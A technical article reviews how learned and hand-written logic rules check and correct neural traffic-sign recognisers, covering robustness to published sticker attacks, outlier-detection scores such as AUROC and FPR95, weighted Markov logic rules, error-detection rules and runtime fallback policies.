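Chaghazardi and colleagues (2023) had a program learn the rule for stop signs instead of writing it themselves. They used inductive logic programming, which takes facts, positive examples and negative examples, and searches for a rule that covers as many positive examples and as few negative ones as possible.

To produce the facts, the software removed the background of each image, reduced the noise and extracted colours and shapes with OpenCV. EasyOCR, a text reader that itself relies on neural networks, searched for words and numbers. A word counted as a close match for "stop" if it shared at least three letters with it, so "stp" and "top" both qualified. The facts for a typical stop sign were that it contained red and white, was an octagon and had a word closely matching "stop". For a 30 sign, they were that it contained red and white, was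 a circle and had the number 30.

The team tried two learning programs. Aleph starts from one positive example, builds a very specific rule from everything known about it and then simplifies that rule. Metagol fills in templates supplied by the user, including one that links two facts through something they share. Both arrived at the same rule:

$$\text{hasWord}(s,w) \wedge \text{closeMatch}(w,\text{stop}) \rightarrow \text{stop}(s)$$

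Metagol needed one stop sign and one other sign to find the rule. Aleph needed eight of each, and its accuracy was around 65% with two of each. These figures are averages over 100 random selections of training images. A companion workshop paper, *A Logic-based Compositional Generalisation Approach for Robust Traffic Sign Detection*, reports using ten stop signs and ten other signs, all from Wikimedia Commons. Training on eight of each therefore left only four images for testing. The paper also reports a rule for 45 mph signs, which requires a number with the digits 45.

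The team then tested the stop-sign rule on signs altered by two published attacks. Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2) changes a real sign with black and white stickers or subtler markings. The test images showed these signs from several angles. AdvCam adds natural-looking stains, which had earlier led a classifier to label a stop sign "barbershop". For comparison, the papers used a conventional classifier trained on GTSRB, and the companion paper added a Siamese network, which learns from a few images by judging whether two of them match.

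| Test images | GTSRB classifier, main paper | GTSRB classifier, companion paper | Siamese network | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 100% | 97.6% | 100% | 100% |
| RP2, subtle | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| RP2, graffiti style | 0% | 0% | 35.9% | 100% |
| RP2, art style | 6.6% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| AdvCam | 66.6% | 83.3% | 47.5% | 100% |

According to the companion paper, the classifier learned from 35,000 images, the Siamese network from 18, Aleph from 16 and Metagol from two. The gap in accuracy under attack is large, but the comparison is biased towards the rule because both attacks were designed to fool image classifiers, and no stickers were designed to fool EasyOCR. The figure of two training images also excludes the data used to train EasyOCR. Neither paper gives the number of attacked images. It may have been as small as six, since four and five correct answers out of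 six would give 66.6% and 83.3%.

The rule also does not use shape or colour, although the software extracted both, so it depends on a single detector. If a sticker covers two letters of STOP, the rule fails to identify the sign, regardless of its shape. The loose matching also causes false positives, since "shop" shares three letters with "stop". The rule is therefore fragile as a replacement for a classifier. It is more useful alongside one, because it relies on the lettering, which the stickers in these tests left legible. The 45 mph rule would help less against McAfee's tape, which altered a digit and could well mislead a digit reader too.

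The 2024 paper by the same team covers eleven types of sign and replaces the classical tools with one neural network that reports class, shape and colour. The team trained it on 1,650 images. Aleph learned one rule for each class, and the team built these rules into the network's training. On stop signs from five attack datasets, the network was most accurate with rules scored by the minimum, less accurate with rules scored by the product, and least accurate when trained without rules. On unaltered signs, the minimum version was only marginally better than the network without rules. The paper gives the example of a learned rule that a red circle is a "no passing" sign, which would also match every speed limit sign in the full GTSRB.

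Many inductive logic programming systems accept only facts that are true or false, so uncertain detections must be converted to one or the other before learning starts. Propper, the system presented in *Towards Probabilistic Inductive Logic Programming with Neurosymbolic Inference and Relaxation* (Hillerström and Burghouts, 2024), accepts probabilities and tolerates flawed facts. It learned patterns of relations between objects in noisy images from as few as eight examples, and it outperformed a version limited to true-or-false facts.

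### Independent and shared errors

Every added detector is another chance to reject a correct reading. Suppose the classifier is right, the rules mention five attributes, and each detector reads its attribute correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that at least one is wrong, and so breaks a rule, is

$$1 - 0.98^5 \approx 0.096$$

The check would flag 9.6% of correct signs. To bring that down to 2%, each detector would have to be right about 99.6% of the time. Kirchheim and colleagues had this problem with a set of primate photographs and eight detectors. The classifier had mislabelled 46.8% of the ordinary photographs that their check rejected. In the other 53.2%, the label was correct and another detector had caused the violation.

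How much the added detectors help depends on how their errors are related to the classifier's. Suppose an attack fools the classifier with probability 0.9. To get past a rule about shape, it must also make the shape detector report the shape that matches the false label. For example, an attack that makes a stop sign look like a speed limit to the classifier must make the detector report a circle, because "triangle" would still violate the rule. If this happens with independent probability *q*, 0.9*q* of all attacks succeed undetected. With *q* = 0.3, that is 27%. If the detector always fails together with the classifier, and in the matching way, it is 90%.

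Real detectors probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Let *c* be the share of attacks that affect the classifier and all the detectors together, and let the *k* detectors fail independently in the remaining cases. The share of attacks that passes unseen is then

$$0.9\,\bigl(c + (1-c)\,q^k\bigr)$$

The table uses *q* = 0.3 and, for the partly shared case, *c* = 0.2.

| Detectors | Correct signs flagged | Attacks unseen, independent errors | Attacks unseen, partly shared errors | Attacks unseen, fully shared errors |
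|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 27% | 39.6% | 90% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 8.1% | 24.5% | 90% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 0.2% | 18.2% | 90% |

Two detectors with independent errors let through fewer than half as many attacks as five detectors with partly shared errors, and they wrongly flag fewer correct signs. When errors are partly shared, adding detectors cannot reduce the share of attacks let through below 18%, because 18% of attacks fool every detector at once. Independence of errors therefore matters more than the number of rules. The analysis of KEMLP, a method that uses attribute detectors to correct a classifier, assumes this kind of independence. Shape and colour detectors do not help when an attack turns one speed limit into another, because the shape and colour stay the same.

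Engineers can make errors more independent by basing each detector on a different feature. An outline, a patch of colour and a printed word occupy different parts of the sign, so a sticker that spoils one may leave the others intact. However, attackers can also target the detectors themselves. In experiments on bird images, *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) found that concept bottlenecks could make a model more resistant to geometric changes but also exposed it to attacks on the attributes.

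Different training data also help, probably more than different network designs. Mishra and Lone trained three recognisers with different architectures only on daytime images of Indian signs and tested them at night. All three did badly. The detector YOLO-TS scored 5.31% on a standard measure of detection, and the classifiers' average precision across classes was between 54% and 71%. Adding night-time images to the training set raised both detection and classification above 90%. A check built from the daytime versions would have relied on three networks that all did badly at night, despite their different designs.

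A different sensor can remove a cause of error that all camera-based detectors share. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, supplies its own light and could detect the outline of a sign on an unlit road. Distance measurements alone don't reveal printed digits, so lidar would support a rule about a sign's shape but not one about the posted number. A second camera is cheaper and would not have the same water drops on its lens, but it would record the same tape on the sign.

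Engineers can measure how independent the classifier's and the shape detector's errors are by counting how often both are wrong on the same labelled test image. If each is wrong on 10% of images and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 1%. If both are wrong on 5%, they share a weakness. Engineers should count errors separately for night-time, damaged and attacked signs, since two detectors whose errors are independent in daylight can still fail together in the dark.

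## Scoring how badly an output breaks the rules

If three networks label a sign "stop sign", "circle" and "red", a program can reject the combined output because stop signs are octagonal. It can also score the violation and weigh that score against other evidence about the image. LogicOOD, the check Kirchheim and colleagues applied to GTSRB, rejects such outputs. In 2025 Kirchheim and Ortmeier weighted the rules instead, which made little difference on traffic signs but a large difference on photographs of faces.

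### Rejecting every violation

LogicOOD gives each image an outlier score, which is meant to be high when the image is unlike the training data. Write *z* for the combination of class, shape and colour that the networks report, and *S* for the 43 combinations that the rules allow:

$$D(x) = \begin{cases} \frac{1}{n}\sum_i D_i(x) & \text{if } z \in S \\ \tau & \text{if } z \notin S \end{cases}$$

$D_i$ is the negative of network *i*'s confidence, and τ is the score at which the alarm goes off. Three networks with confidences of 99%, 98% and 97% give a score of −0.98, while three networks at 50% give −0.5, which is more suspicious. Any violation sets off the alarm, however confident the networks are.

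The confidence part is needed because an unfamiliar image can satisfy the rules by chance. Kirchheim and colleagues show two images that are not traffic signs but that the class network labelled "priority road" with 100% confidence. A priority-road sign is a yellow square. The other networks classified the first image as a red square, which broke the rules, and the second as a yellow square, which satisfied them. An extended version of the check caught the second image by adding a network that separates traffic signs from other pictures and a rule that every input must show a sign. But another unfamiliar image, classified as a blue circle and labelled "keep left", passed even the extended version.

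Adding a rule to a hard check can only shrink the set of allowed combinations, so the check never accepts something it used to reject. The paper concludes that extra rules and detectors tend to make the system "increasingly unusable but not increasingly unsafe". That is too optimistic for a car, because discarding a correct reading of a stop sign can also be dangerous.

### AUROC and FPR95

Both studies measure how well a score separates unfamiliar images from ordinary ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher outlier score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. For a check that only passes or rejects, this comes down to

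$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{r_u - r_o}{2}$$

where $r_u$ is the share of unfamiliar images that the check rejects and $r_o$ is the share of ordinary images that it rejects.

FPR95 is the false positive rate at 95% detection. Researchers lower the alarm threshold until 95% of unfamiliar images set off the alarm, then measure the share of ordinary images that also set it off. A lower FPR95 is better. The share of alarms on the road that would be genuine also depends on how rare unfamiliar inputs are.

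Both studies tested the checks on unfamiliar images rather than attacks. The 2025 study used eight sources, including cropped and resized pictures of scenes and objects, photographs of plants and animals, and random noise. A good score therefore shows that a check can tell a traffic sign from a landscape. It doesn't show that the check would notice stickers on a stop sign, let alone the tape that made McAfee's 35 sign read as 85. That tape changed neither the shape nor the colours that these rules test.

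In the 2025 study, hard rules alone gave an AUROC of 86.2% on GTSRB. By the formula above, the rules rejected unfamiliar images about 72 percentage points more often than ordinary signs. If they rejected few ordinary signs, roughly a quarter of the unfamiliar images passed, far more than the 2.5% that would pass if all 1,720 combinations were equally likely. This is probably because the networks all respond to the same picture, so the class network tends to label a blue, round object as a blue, round sign.

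The rules alone had an FPR95 of 93.8% despite a respectable AUROC. This can happen when too few of the unfamiliar images break a rule. If only three quarters do, catching 95% of them requires flagging images that break no rule as well. A check with only two possible scores must then flag everything, which gives an FPR95 of 100%, the figure in the 2024 study. The later average is a little lower, presumably because more than 95% of the images broke a rule in some tests, such as those with random noise. At either rate, shape and colour rules can only supplement an ordinary detector of unfamiliar images, not replace it.

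### Giving each rule a weight

Kirchheim and Ortmeier use a Markov logic network, a method that Richardson and Domingos published in 2006. It attaches a weight $w_i$ to each rule and assigns every possible combination *z* a probability:

$$P(z) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Bigl(\sum_i w_i\,\varphi_i(z)\Bigr), \qquad Z = \sum_{z'} \exp\Bigl(\sum_i w_i\,\varphi_i(z')\Bigr)$$

In this study, $\varphi_i(z)$ is 1 if *z* satisfies rule *i* and 0 if it does not. The normalising sum *Z* runs over all possible combinations and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Breaking a rule with weight *w* divides the probability by $e^w$. A weight of zero has no effect, and a hard rule has infinite weight. Weights can also be negative, which makes combinations that break the rule more probable.

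A program learns the weights by making the combinations seen in the training images as probable as possible. A rule that training images rarely break therefore gets a large weight. If no training image breaks a rule, a larger weight always fits the data better, so the final value depends on when the program stops. Kirchheim and Ortmeier stop after ten rounds of optimisation.

Once the program has learned the weights, it no longer needs *Z*. The sum is the same for every image, so dividing by it cannot change which of two images is more probable. The exponential can't change the order either, because it always rises when its input rises. Leaving out both and reversing the sign gives the outlier score:

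$$D_M(x) = -\sum_i w_i\,\varphi_i(x)$$

Without *Z*, the score is no longer a probability, but a detector that only ranks images can work without one. Leaving out *Z* saves more computation as the number of attributes grows. *Z* has 1,720 terms for the traffic signs and 16,384 for 14 yes-or-no attributes, and each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of terms.

### A stop sign seen as round

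Suppose the networks report a red, round stop sign. This breaks the stop-sign rule, which requires a red octagon. The other 42 rules concern other classes, so their left sides are false and they are satisfied. The stop-sign rule has a learned weight of about 4.89, so if all the weights add up to *W*, the outlier score rises from −*W* to −*W* + 4.89. Since $e^{4.89} \approx 133$, the network assigns a round stop sign a probability about 133 times lower than an octagonal one.

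A green, round "stop sign" would get the same score as a red, round one, because a single rule covers both colour and shape. For the score to reflect how many attributes are wrong, an engineer would have to split the rule in two. Since the class network gives one label per image, no image can break more than one of the 43 rules, so the weights can only rank violations of one class's rule against violations of another's. This probably explains why, without help from another detector, weighted and hard rules had almost the same AUROC on GTSRB, 86.16% and 86.17%.

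### Combining the rules with an ordinary detector

An ordinary detector of unfamiliar images looks for unusual patterns in a network's outputs or internal activity. Its scores come on a different scale from the rule score, so Kirchheim and Ortmeier first convert them. For an image with detector score *D*(*x*), they estimate the share of ordinary images that would score at least as high:

$$p(x) = P\bigl(D(X) \ge D(x)\bigr)$$

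A typical image might have a *p* of 0.6 and a very odd one 0.01. The estimate comes from a smooth curve, a generalised extreme value distribution, fitted to the scores of ordinary images. The combined score is the product:

$$D'(x) = D_M(x) \times p(x)$$

A small example system has three rules with weights of 4.89, 3 and 2, which add up to 9.89. The 4.89 is the learned stop-sign weight, and the other two weights are invented.

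| Image | Rule score | *p* | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octagonal stop sign, typical image | −9.89 | 0.6 | −5.93 |
| Round stop sign, typical image | −5.00 | 0.6 | −3.00 |
| Octagonal stop sign, less typical image | −9.89 | 0.3 | −2.97 |

Scores closer to zero are more suspicious. In this system, breaking the stop-sign rule counts about as much as a drop in *p* from 0.6 to 0.3.

How much a violation counts against the detector's evidence depends on the other rules. With 43 rules of equal weight, one violation would change the rule score by only 1/43, or about 2%. If the formula had kept the exponential, a violation would divide the product by 133 regardless of the number of other rules. Leaving out the exponential is therefore harmless when the rules are used alone, but it changes how much a violation counts in the product. Engineers who add rules to such a system should check that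 a single violation still makes a difference.

The conversion to *p* also matters. With an ensemble as the ordinary detector, the AUROC on GTSRB was 99.88% with the extreme value curve and 99.07% with a bell curve. Without conversion, it was 86.16%, no better than the rules alone.

### Hard rules on signs and on faces

The comparison covers GTSRB and CelebA. CelebA contains about 200,000 celebrity face photos labelled with yes-or-no attributes such as "young" and "no beard". The ensemble averages the confidence of its networks. The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images. All figures are averages over ten training runs.

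| Detector | GTSRB AUROC | GTSRB FPR95 | CelebA AUROC | CelebA FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard rules alone | 86.2% | 93.8% | 51.1% | 91.6% |
| Weighted rules alone | 86.2% | 93.8% | 84.1% | 41.6% |
| Ensemble alone | 99.80% | 0.86% | 83.4% | 43.1% |
| Ensemble and hard rules | 99.85% | 0.48% | 54.5% | 76.6% |
| Ensemble and weighted rules | 99.89% | 0.54% | 90.4% | 24.8% |
| Mahalanobis alone | 99.23% | 1.85% | 95.1% | 17.8% |
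| Mahalanobis and weighted rules | 99.71% | 1.20% | 96.0% | 14.2% |

On traffic signs, the ensemble alone would wrongly flag 86 of every 10,000 ordinary signs while catching 95% of the unfamiliar images. Weighted rules reduce this to 54 and hard rules to 48, but the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, so it isn't a reason to prefer hard rules. The ensemble's AUROC was already very high, which left little room for improvement. SHE, a weaker detector, gained more, and its AUROC rose from 84.1% to 95.0% with weighted rules.

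Hard rules work on GTSRB because the rules are nearly always true. Every stop sign in the dataset is meant to be a red octagon, and the shape and colour networks were trained on labels that follow this rule. A violation is strong evidence that something is wrong, so treating it as conclusive causes few errors.

The five rules for CelebA are much looser. One is that every face is young, so a hard check rejects every person whom the networks classify as older. The AUROC formula implies that the hard rules rejected unfamiliar images only about 2 percentage points more often than ordinary faces. When Kirchheim and Ortmeier added the hard rules to the ensemble, its AUROC fell from 83.4% to 54.5%. When the program instead learned how much weight to give each rule, the same ensemble reached 90.4%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the hard check, though, because a search had picked these rules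 for how well they worked with weights.

True rules can also fail if the detectors are unreliable. In the primate experiment by Kirchheim and colleagues, the rules were true by definition, for example that every gibbon is an ape. Adding them to the ensemble still lowered its AUROC from 95.9% to 92.2%, because errors by the eight detectors made the check reject many ordinary photographs. Some of these rejections were useful, since almost half of the rejected photographs had been given the wrong label, compared with 18.6% of all ordinary ones. AUROC and FPR95 count every such rejection as a false alarm because the photograph did show a primate, so they understate how useful the rules are for catching misreadings. On 33 types of fruit, where the check needed only a type detector and a colour detector, the rules raised the AUROC from 98.2% to 98.5%.

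Training an extra network on examples of unfamiliar images improved both methods further. On GTSRB, the ensemble with weighted rules and this network had an FPR95 of 0.13%. On CelebA, the extra network reduced FPR95 from 24.8% to 8.3%. Adding the network doesn't require retraining the rest of the system, although suitable examples have to be collected.

### Shared layers, number of rules and speed

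Kirchheim and Ortmeier also tested a version in which class, shape and colour shared one encoder and each had only one linear layer of its own. The encoder is the part of the network that turns an image into numbers. On GTSRB, the AUROC of hard rules fell from 86.2% to 47.7%, and that of weighted rules fell to 53.6%. They had expected some drop, because shared layers tend to produce shared mistakes.

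Shared mistakes cannot be the whole explanation. If the networks had merely agreed too often, unfamiliar images would have passed the rules. The AUROC would then have fallen towards 50% but not below it, and adding the rules to the ensemble would not have harmed it. But adding hard rules to the shared-encoder ensemble reduced its AUROC from 99.1% to 57.0%, which can only happen if the rules reject many ordinary signs. The FPR95 of 60.0% suggests that they rejected more than half. Perhaps one linear layer per attribute was too little to detect shape and colour accurately. If so, the problem lies in this particular design, and a shared encoder with better attribute detectors might do much less badly.

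With the shared encoder, weighted rules lowered the ensemble's score only slightly, from 99.1% to 98.9%, whereas hard rules caused it to collapse.

In another test, the team added rules gradually. With only a few rules, the weighted check was barely better than guessing, but it improved steadily as more were added. The stop-sign rule helped more than most, possibly because the class network often labels unfamiliar images as stop signs, and a rule can only apply when the network reports its class. An engineer short of time could therefore start by writing rules for the classes that a network most often assigns to unrelated pictures.

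Both the rules and the ensemble performed better with more accurate networks. The rules alone reached 81.9% AUROC with ResNet-18, an older and smaller design, and 90.3% with a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and relates them to each other. Adding the rules cut the ensemble's FPR95 from 10.1% to 8.3% with ResNet-18 and from 0.28% to 0.17% with the transformer.

Checking all 43 rules took several milliseconds per batch on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. This time stayed about the same as batches grew, and above 128 images the networks took most of the total time. A car handles only a few images at once, so checking the rules would take up a larger share of its computing time than it did with large batches.

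### Rules found by search

Nobody had written rules for CelebA, so Kirchheim and Ortmeier had a program look for them. From 14 attributes it built 702 candidates, such as "if A, then B" or "if not A, then B". It went through them one at a time, trained the weighted detector with each candidate added, and kept the candidate if the AUROC on a validation set rose by at least one percentage point. The validation set mixed faces with photographs of textures. The program kept five rules:

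- Every face is young.
- Heavy makeup implies gray hair.
- Lipstick implies gray hair.
- Lipstick implies no beard.
- Anyone who is not male has no beard.

The two rules about gray hair are false, but they helped, probably because the program gave them negative weights. Many celebrities wear makeup and do not have gray hair, so breaking the rule is normal for a face in this collection. With a weight of −1, for example, such a face would get a lower outlier score than one that satisfied the rule. A picture of rough stone might lead the networks to report both heavy makeup and gray hair, so it would satisfy the rule and get a higher score. A hard check has no negative weights, so it rejects every face with makeup and no gray hair, which helps explain its poor result.

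The search therefore found rules that separate celebrity photographs from textures, which are not necessarily facts about faces. Its results depended on which unfamiliar images it used. The team repeated the search with each of its other image sources and tested the rules on the sources left out. The rules usually improved on the Mahalanobis method, but those found with one kind of random noise made it worse. Without the requirement of a one-point gain, the program kept 40 rules and overfitted, so the rules worked less well on new images than on the validation images.

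Kirchheim and Ortmeier warn that even a plausible rule, such as the last one, can build a bias against minorities into a system, since some women have beards. Because the rules are explicit, a person can read them and remove or reweight the bad ones. For traffic signs, that means reading every learned rule before use, testing it on images from a new source, and never making it a hard constraint just because it raised a score.

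### Learning when a particular network is wrong

A group around Paulo Shakarian, now at Syracuse University, learns rules of a different kind. The rules for GTSRB describe what a correct report looks like, whichever network produced it. Shakarian's group describes the circumstances in which one particular model tends to be wrong. Xi, Scaria and colleagues (2023), in *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification*, introduced the form, with one rule for each class *i*:

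$$\text{error}(x) \leftarrow \text{pred}_i(x) \wedge \bigl(\text{cond}_1(x) \vee \text{cond}_2(x) \vee \dots\bigr)$$

If the model predicts class *i* and any of the listed conditions holds, the program flags a possible error. In *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* (2025), a condition can be anything about the surroundings, the sensor, the model or the accompanying data that could make a prediction wrong. In the paper's example, a model labels cars by make and country, and a rule can mark "Toyota" as an error if the model also reports "US".

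People supply the candidate conditions, and a program chooses among them using labelled examples. Xi and colleagues worked with GPS tracks that a model had to label as walking, cycling, bus, car or train. One condition was a speed above the maximum in the training data. Others came from separate classifiers that each answered yes or no for one class. For each class, the program adds the condition that catches the most errors, as long as the rule does not discard too many correct labels. The limit applies to recall, the share of true members of a class that the model labels correctly. If the model has precision *P* (the share of its labels for the class that are right) and recall *R*, and the rule flags a share *s* of those labels and is right about a share *c* of the flags, then

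$$\text{loss of recall} = (1-c)\,s\,\frac{R}{P}$$

Suppose a network reports 1,000 stop signs, and 800 of the reports are correct and cover 90% of the real stop signs. A rule flags 100 reports as errors, and 70 of them are. Discarding all 100 loses 30 correct reports, so recall falls by 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.8, or about 3.4 percentage points, to 86.6%. Precision rises from 80% to 85.6%, because 770 of the remaining 900 reports are correct. The engineer sets the largest acceptable loss of recall in advance, which is more meaningful than picking a weight.

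The usual measure for these rules is error F1, the harmonic mean of the share of flags that are correct and the share of errors that the rules catch. Error F1 ranged from 0.875 to 0.984 across three models for GPS tracks. For the model with the lowest score, 99.6% of flags were correct and the rules caught 78.0% of errors.

Images proved harder. In *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge*, Kricheli, Vo and colleagues (2024) used pictures with both a specific and a general label, such as "T-72" and "tank". They changed the learning method to maximise error F1 directly, and compared the new version with the older method and with a neural network trained to predict errors.

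| Images | Neural error detector | Rules, older method | Rules, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 80.2% | 82.6% | 83.2% |
| 50 ImageNet classes | 69.0% | 72.8% | 77.8% |
| 36 OpenImages classes | 63.7% | 46.5% | 65.8% |

The new rules had the highest error F1 on all three sets, though only by a small margin on the military vehicles. Even without the hierarchy of labels, the program recovered most of the true constraints, such as the rule that a T-14 must be a tank. This is a better result than "heavy makeup implies gray hair", probably because the program was looking for conditions that accompany wrong labels. A contradiction between two labels is good evidence that one is wrong, but a difference between faces and textures need not correspond to any true rule.

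Error rules can still miss most errors in new conditions. *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* (Leiva, Ngu and colleagues, 2025) found that stricter rules raised precision but lowered recall in tests with simulated aerial images in mixed weather, and combined six models to recover some of the lost recall. *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (Leiva, Ma and colleagues, 2026) replaced hand-written conditions, such as whether a pedestrian's box is centred on the street, with conditions learned from each model's internal representations. For each class, a program summarises the training detections as three typical points. It then uses a new detection's distances from the points of all four classes to estimate the probability of an error.

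The combined system's final F1 score differed by less than 0.002 between the learned and hand-written conditions. A vote among the six models, without any error rules, came within 0.005 of the same score on average, so the small difference is weaker evidence for the learned conditions than it seems. In the mixed weather, 74% of the learned detectors' flags were right, but they caught only 19% of errors. The learned and hand-written conditions caught different errors, but using both did not noticeably improve F1 because the extra flags also removed correct detections.

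For a sign reader, learned error rules could catch mistakes that shape and colour rules miss. If a network often misreads 30 as 80 at night, a program could learn to flag an 80 whenever the image is dark and a separate digit reader detects a 3. The program would need labelled examples of the mistake, and would have to learn the rule again after engineers retrain the network. The rule that a stop sign is a red octagon needs no such examples and still holds when the network changes.

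## Responding to a violation while the system runs

When a speed limit reading of 85 mph on a town street breaks the speed cap rule, the car still needs a limit to follow. The car can't tell from the violation alone whether the reading, the map or the rule is wrong, so a response meant to prevent harm from a misreading can cause harm if the reading was correct.

### What the simple responses cost

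Suppose a car on a 35 mph street misreads McAfee's taped sign as 85, and the cap rejects the reading. The car then joins a highway and correctly reads 70, but the cap rejects that too because the map still places the car on the street. Once the map places the car on the highway and the car has accepted 70, roadworks lower the limit to 45. The car reads the new sign correctly, but a badly written rule that no highway sign shows less than 50 rejects the reading. The table shows the limit, in mph, that the car would use under two simple responses to a rejected reading.

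| | Taped sign | Map error | Roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| True limit | 35 | 70 | 45 |
| Reading | 85 | 70 | 45 |
| Keep the last accepted limit | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| Take the lower of the two | 35 | 35 | 45 |

Keeping the last accepted limit works only when the sign repeats the current one. In the roadworks case the sign announces a change, so the car passes the workers 25 mph too fast. An engineer can reduce this risk by letting the old value expire after a certain distance or when the car changes roads, but then the car needs another fallback.

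Taking the lower of the two values gives a safe result for the taped sign and the roadworks, but in the case of the map error, the car drives at half the speed of the traffic behind it. The method also doesn't protect against misreadings that are too low. If a network reads an 80 sign as 30, the car brakes hard for no reason, even though the check detected the error.

Drivers already report this kind of braking. According to Brussels Signal (2026), cars have braked sharply on motorways after detecting a 70 km/h sign meant only for exiting vehicles, and systems have mistaken a 30 or 50 sign on a parallel road for the motorway limit. The network may have read the number correctly in these cases, but the sign did not apply to the car. A rule about motorway limits could flag the reading, but the car would still brake if it then took the lower value.

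The system can also discard the reading and show no limit. A memorandum from the European Commission describes intelligent speed assistance (ISA) as a system that prompts drivers to slow down while leaving them in full control of their speed. If such a system discards a correct reading, the driver misses one reminder. Discarding a correct reading matters more in a car whose cruise control follows the signs, because the cruise control must still set a speed.

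Discarding a reading makes most sense when the value is almost certainly wrong. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* describes a road test by Thatcham Research, a British car safety organisation. Every car tested displayed limits that are not legal in the UK, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. Thatcham warned that such values could cause harsh braking or acceleration in a car with adaptive cruise control. A rule that accepts only legal limits would have caught these values, and it would rarely discard a correct limit on public roads.

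Such a rule would have left many other errors in place. The best car in the test, a BMW i5, showed the correct limit for 98.39% of the distance but handled only 90.3% of the changes in limit correctly. Auto Express reports that when the Tesla was wrong, it was usually 10 mph too high or too low, while the BMW's errors were much larger. An error of 10 mph often gives another legal limit.

The car can also prompt the driver to check the sign and the road. This works well if prompts are rare, but in the earlier example with five attribute detectors, the check flagged almost ten of every hundred correctly read signs. Auto Express reports that implausible readings lead drivers to switch the system off, and frequent needless prompts would probably have the same effect. An attacker could also trigger such prompts. This option is unavailable in a car without a driver.

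All these responses treat the reading and the fallback the same way, no matter how strong the evidence for the violation is. The alternative is to estimate which report is wrong and correct it.

### Changing as few reports as possible

A simple way to correct a set of reports is to make the smallest change that satisfies every rule. Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) tested this in *ROAD-R* on videos recorded from a car. Six networks used 41 labels to describe road users, traffic lights, actions and locations. The team wrote 243 rules, such as that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. At least 90% of the networks' predictions broke a rule.

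A program called a MaxSAT solver searched for the correction. It assigns a penalty to changing each label and finds the set of changes with the lowest total penalty that satisfies every rule. The search took at most about a millisecond. When every change carried the same penalty, the solver changed as few labels as possible, and all six networks became slightly less accurate. One network's score on a standard measure of detection fell from 30.12 to 29.86.

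The problem was the choice of label to change, not the rules, because the team had kept only rules that held for every correct label in the dataset. If a network labels a light both red and green, removing either colour takes one change, so counting changes doesn't determine which to remove. Giunchiglia and colleagues then penalised changing a label more heavily if the network was usually accurate on that label. With these penalties, the corrections never lowered the score. The gains were small, at most 0.18 points on the same measure, but the outputs now satisfied all 243 rules.

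A more cautious policy changes only the answers the network is unsure about. *Sim-to-Real Traffic Scene Understanding by Decoupling Semantics from Caption Generation with V-JEPA* (2026) does this for questions about traffic videos. Its network answers each question separately, so it can give contradictory answers about the relative positions of two road users. A correction step that needs no further training raised accuracy from 81.28% to 87.09%. Making answers to related questions agree added 1.63 points, making answers change smoothly over time added 3.82, and using how common each answer was in the training data added the remaining 0.36.

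The step changes an answer only if an alternative scores nearly as high. This keeps a bad rule from overturning confident correct answers, but it also leaves confident errors in place. For example, it would not have corrected the "direction" label that Mishra and colleagues' classifier gave the decorative board with 89% confidence. A system needs evidence from outside the network to overrule a confident answer.

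### How KEMLP combines a classifier with its detectors

*Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) uses attribute detectors as evidence for classifying a sign. In its system, KEMLP, the main model is an ordinary sign classifier, and auxiliary models detect properties such as an octagonal border. Logical rules connect each auxiliary model to the final answer.

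A permissive model detects a sufficient condition, such as "if the sign is octagonal, it is a stop sign." A preventive model detects a necessary condition, such as "if the sign is a stop sign, it is octagonal." The same property can serve both roles, and KEMLP uses one octagon detector of each type for stop signs.

The system combines the reports in a factor graph, a diagram that links variables through terms called factors. Here each factor links one model's report to the final answer and adds a weight to every answer that is compatible with the report. Let *o* be 1 if the final answer is "stop sign" and 0 if it is not. Let $s_*$ be the main model's report, $s_i$ the report of permissive model *i* and $s_j$ that of preventive model *j*, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. Then

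$$P(o) \propto \exp\Bigl(b_o + w_*[o = s_*] + \sum_i w_i[s_i \rightarrow o] + \sum_j w_j[o \rightarrow s_j]\Bigr)$$

A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if false. The bias $b_o$ can favour one answer before any report arrives. KEMLP is a Markov logic network like the one Kirchheim and Ortmeier used. They scored how unusual the reports were, while KEMLP computes the most probable answer given the reports.

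Suppose the main model reports a stop sign and has a weight of 2. A preventive octagon detector with a weight of 3 reports no octagon, and there is no bias. The answer "stop sign" agrees with the main model but breaks the octagon rule, so its total is 2. The answer "not a stop sign" contradicts the main model but satisfies the rule, which applies only to stop signs, so its total is 3. The probability of a stop sign is

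$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^3} = \frac{1}{1+e} \approx 0.27$$

KEMLP would reject the label. The table shows how the result depends on the type of detector, with the same weights throughout.

| Main model reports | Octagon detector | Detector reports | Probability of a stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | Preventive | No octagon | 0.27 |
| Stop sign | Preventive | Octagon | 0.88 |
| Not a stop sign | Permissive | Octagon | 0.73 |
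| Not a stop sign | Permissive | No octagon | 0.12 |

The main model alone would give 0.88 when it reports a stop sign and 0.12 when it does not. A preventive detector therefore changes the result only when it reports that the property is missing. A permissive detector changes the result only when it reports that the property is present, and it can recover a stop sign that the main model missed.

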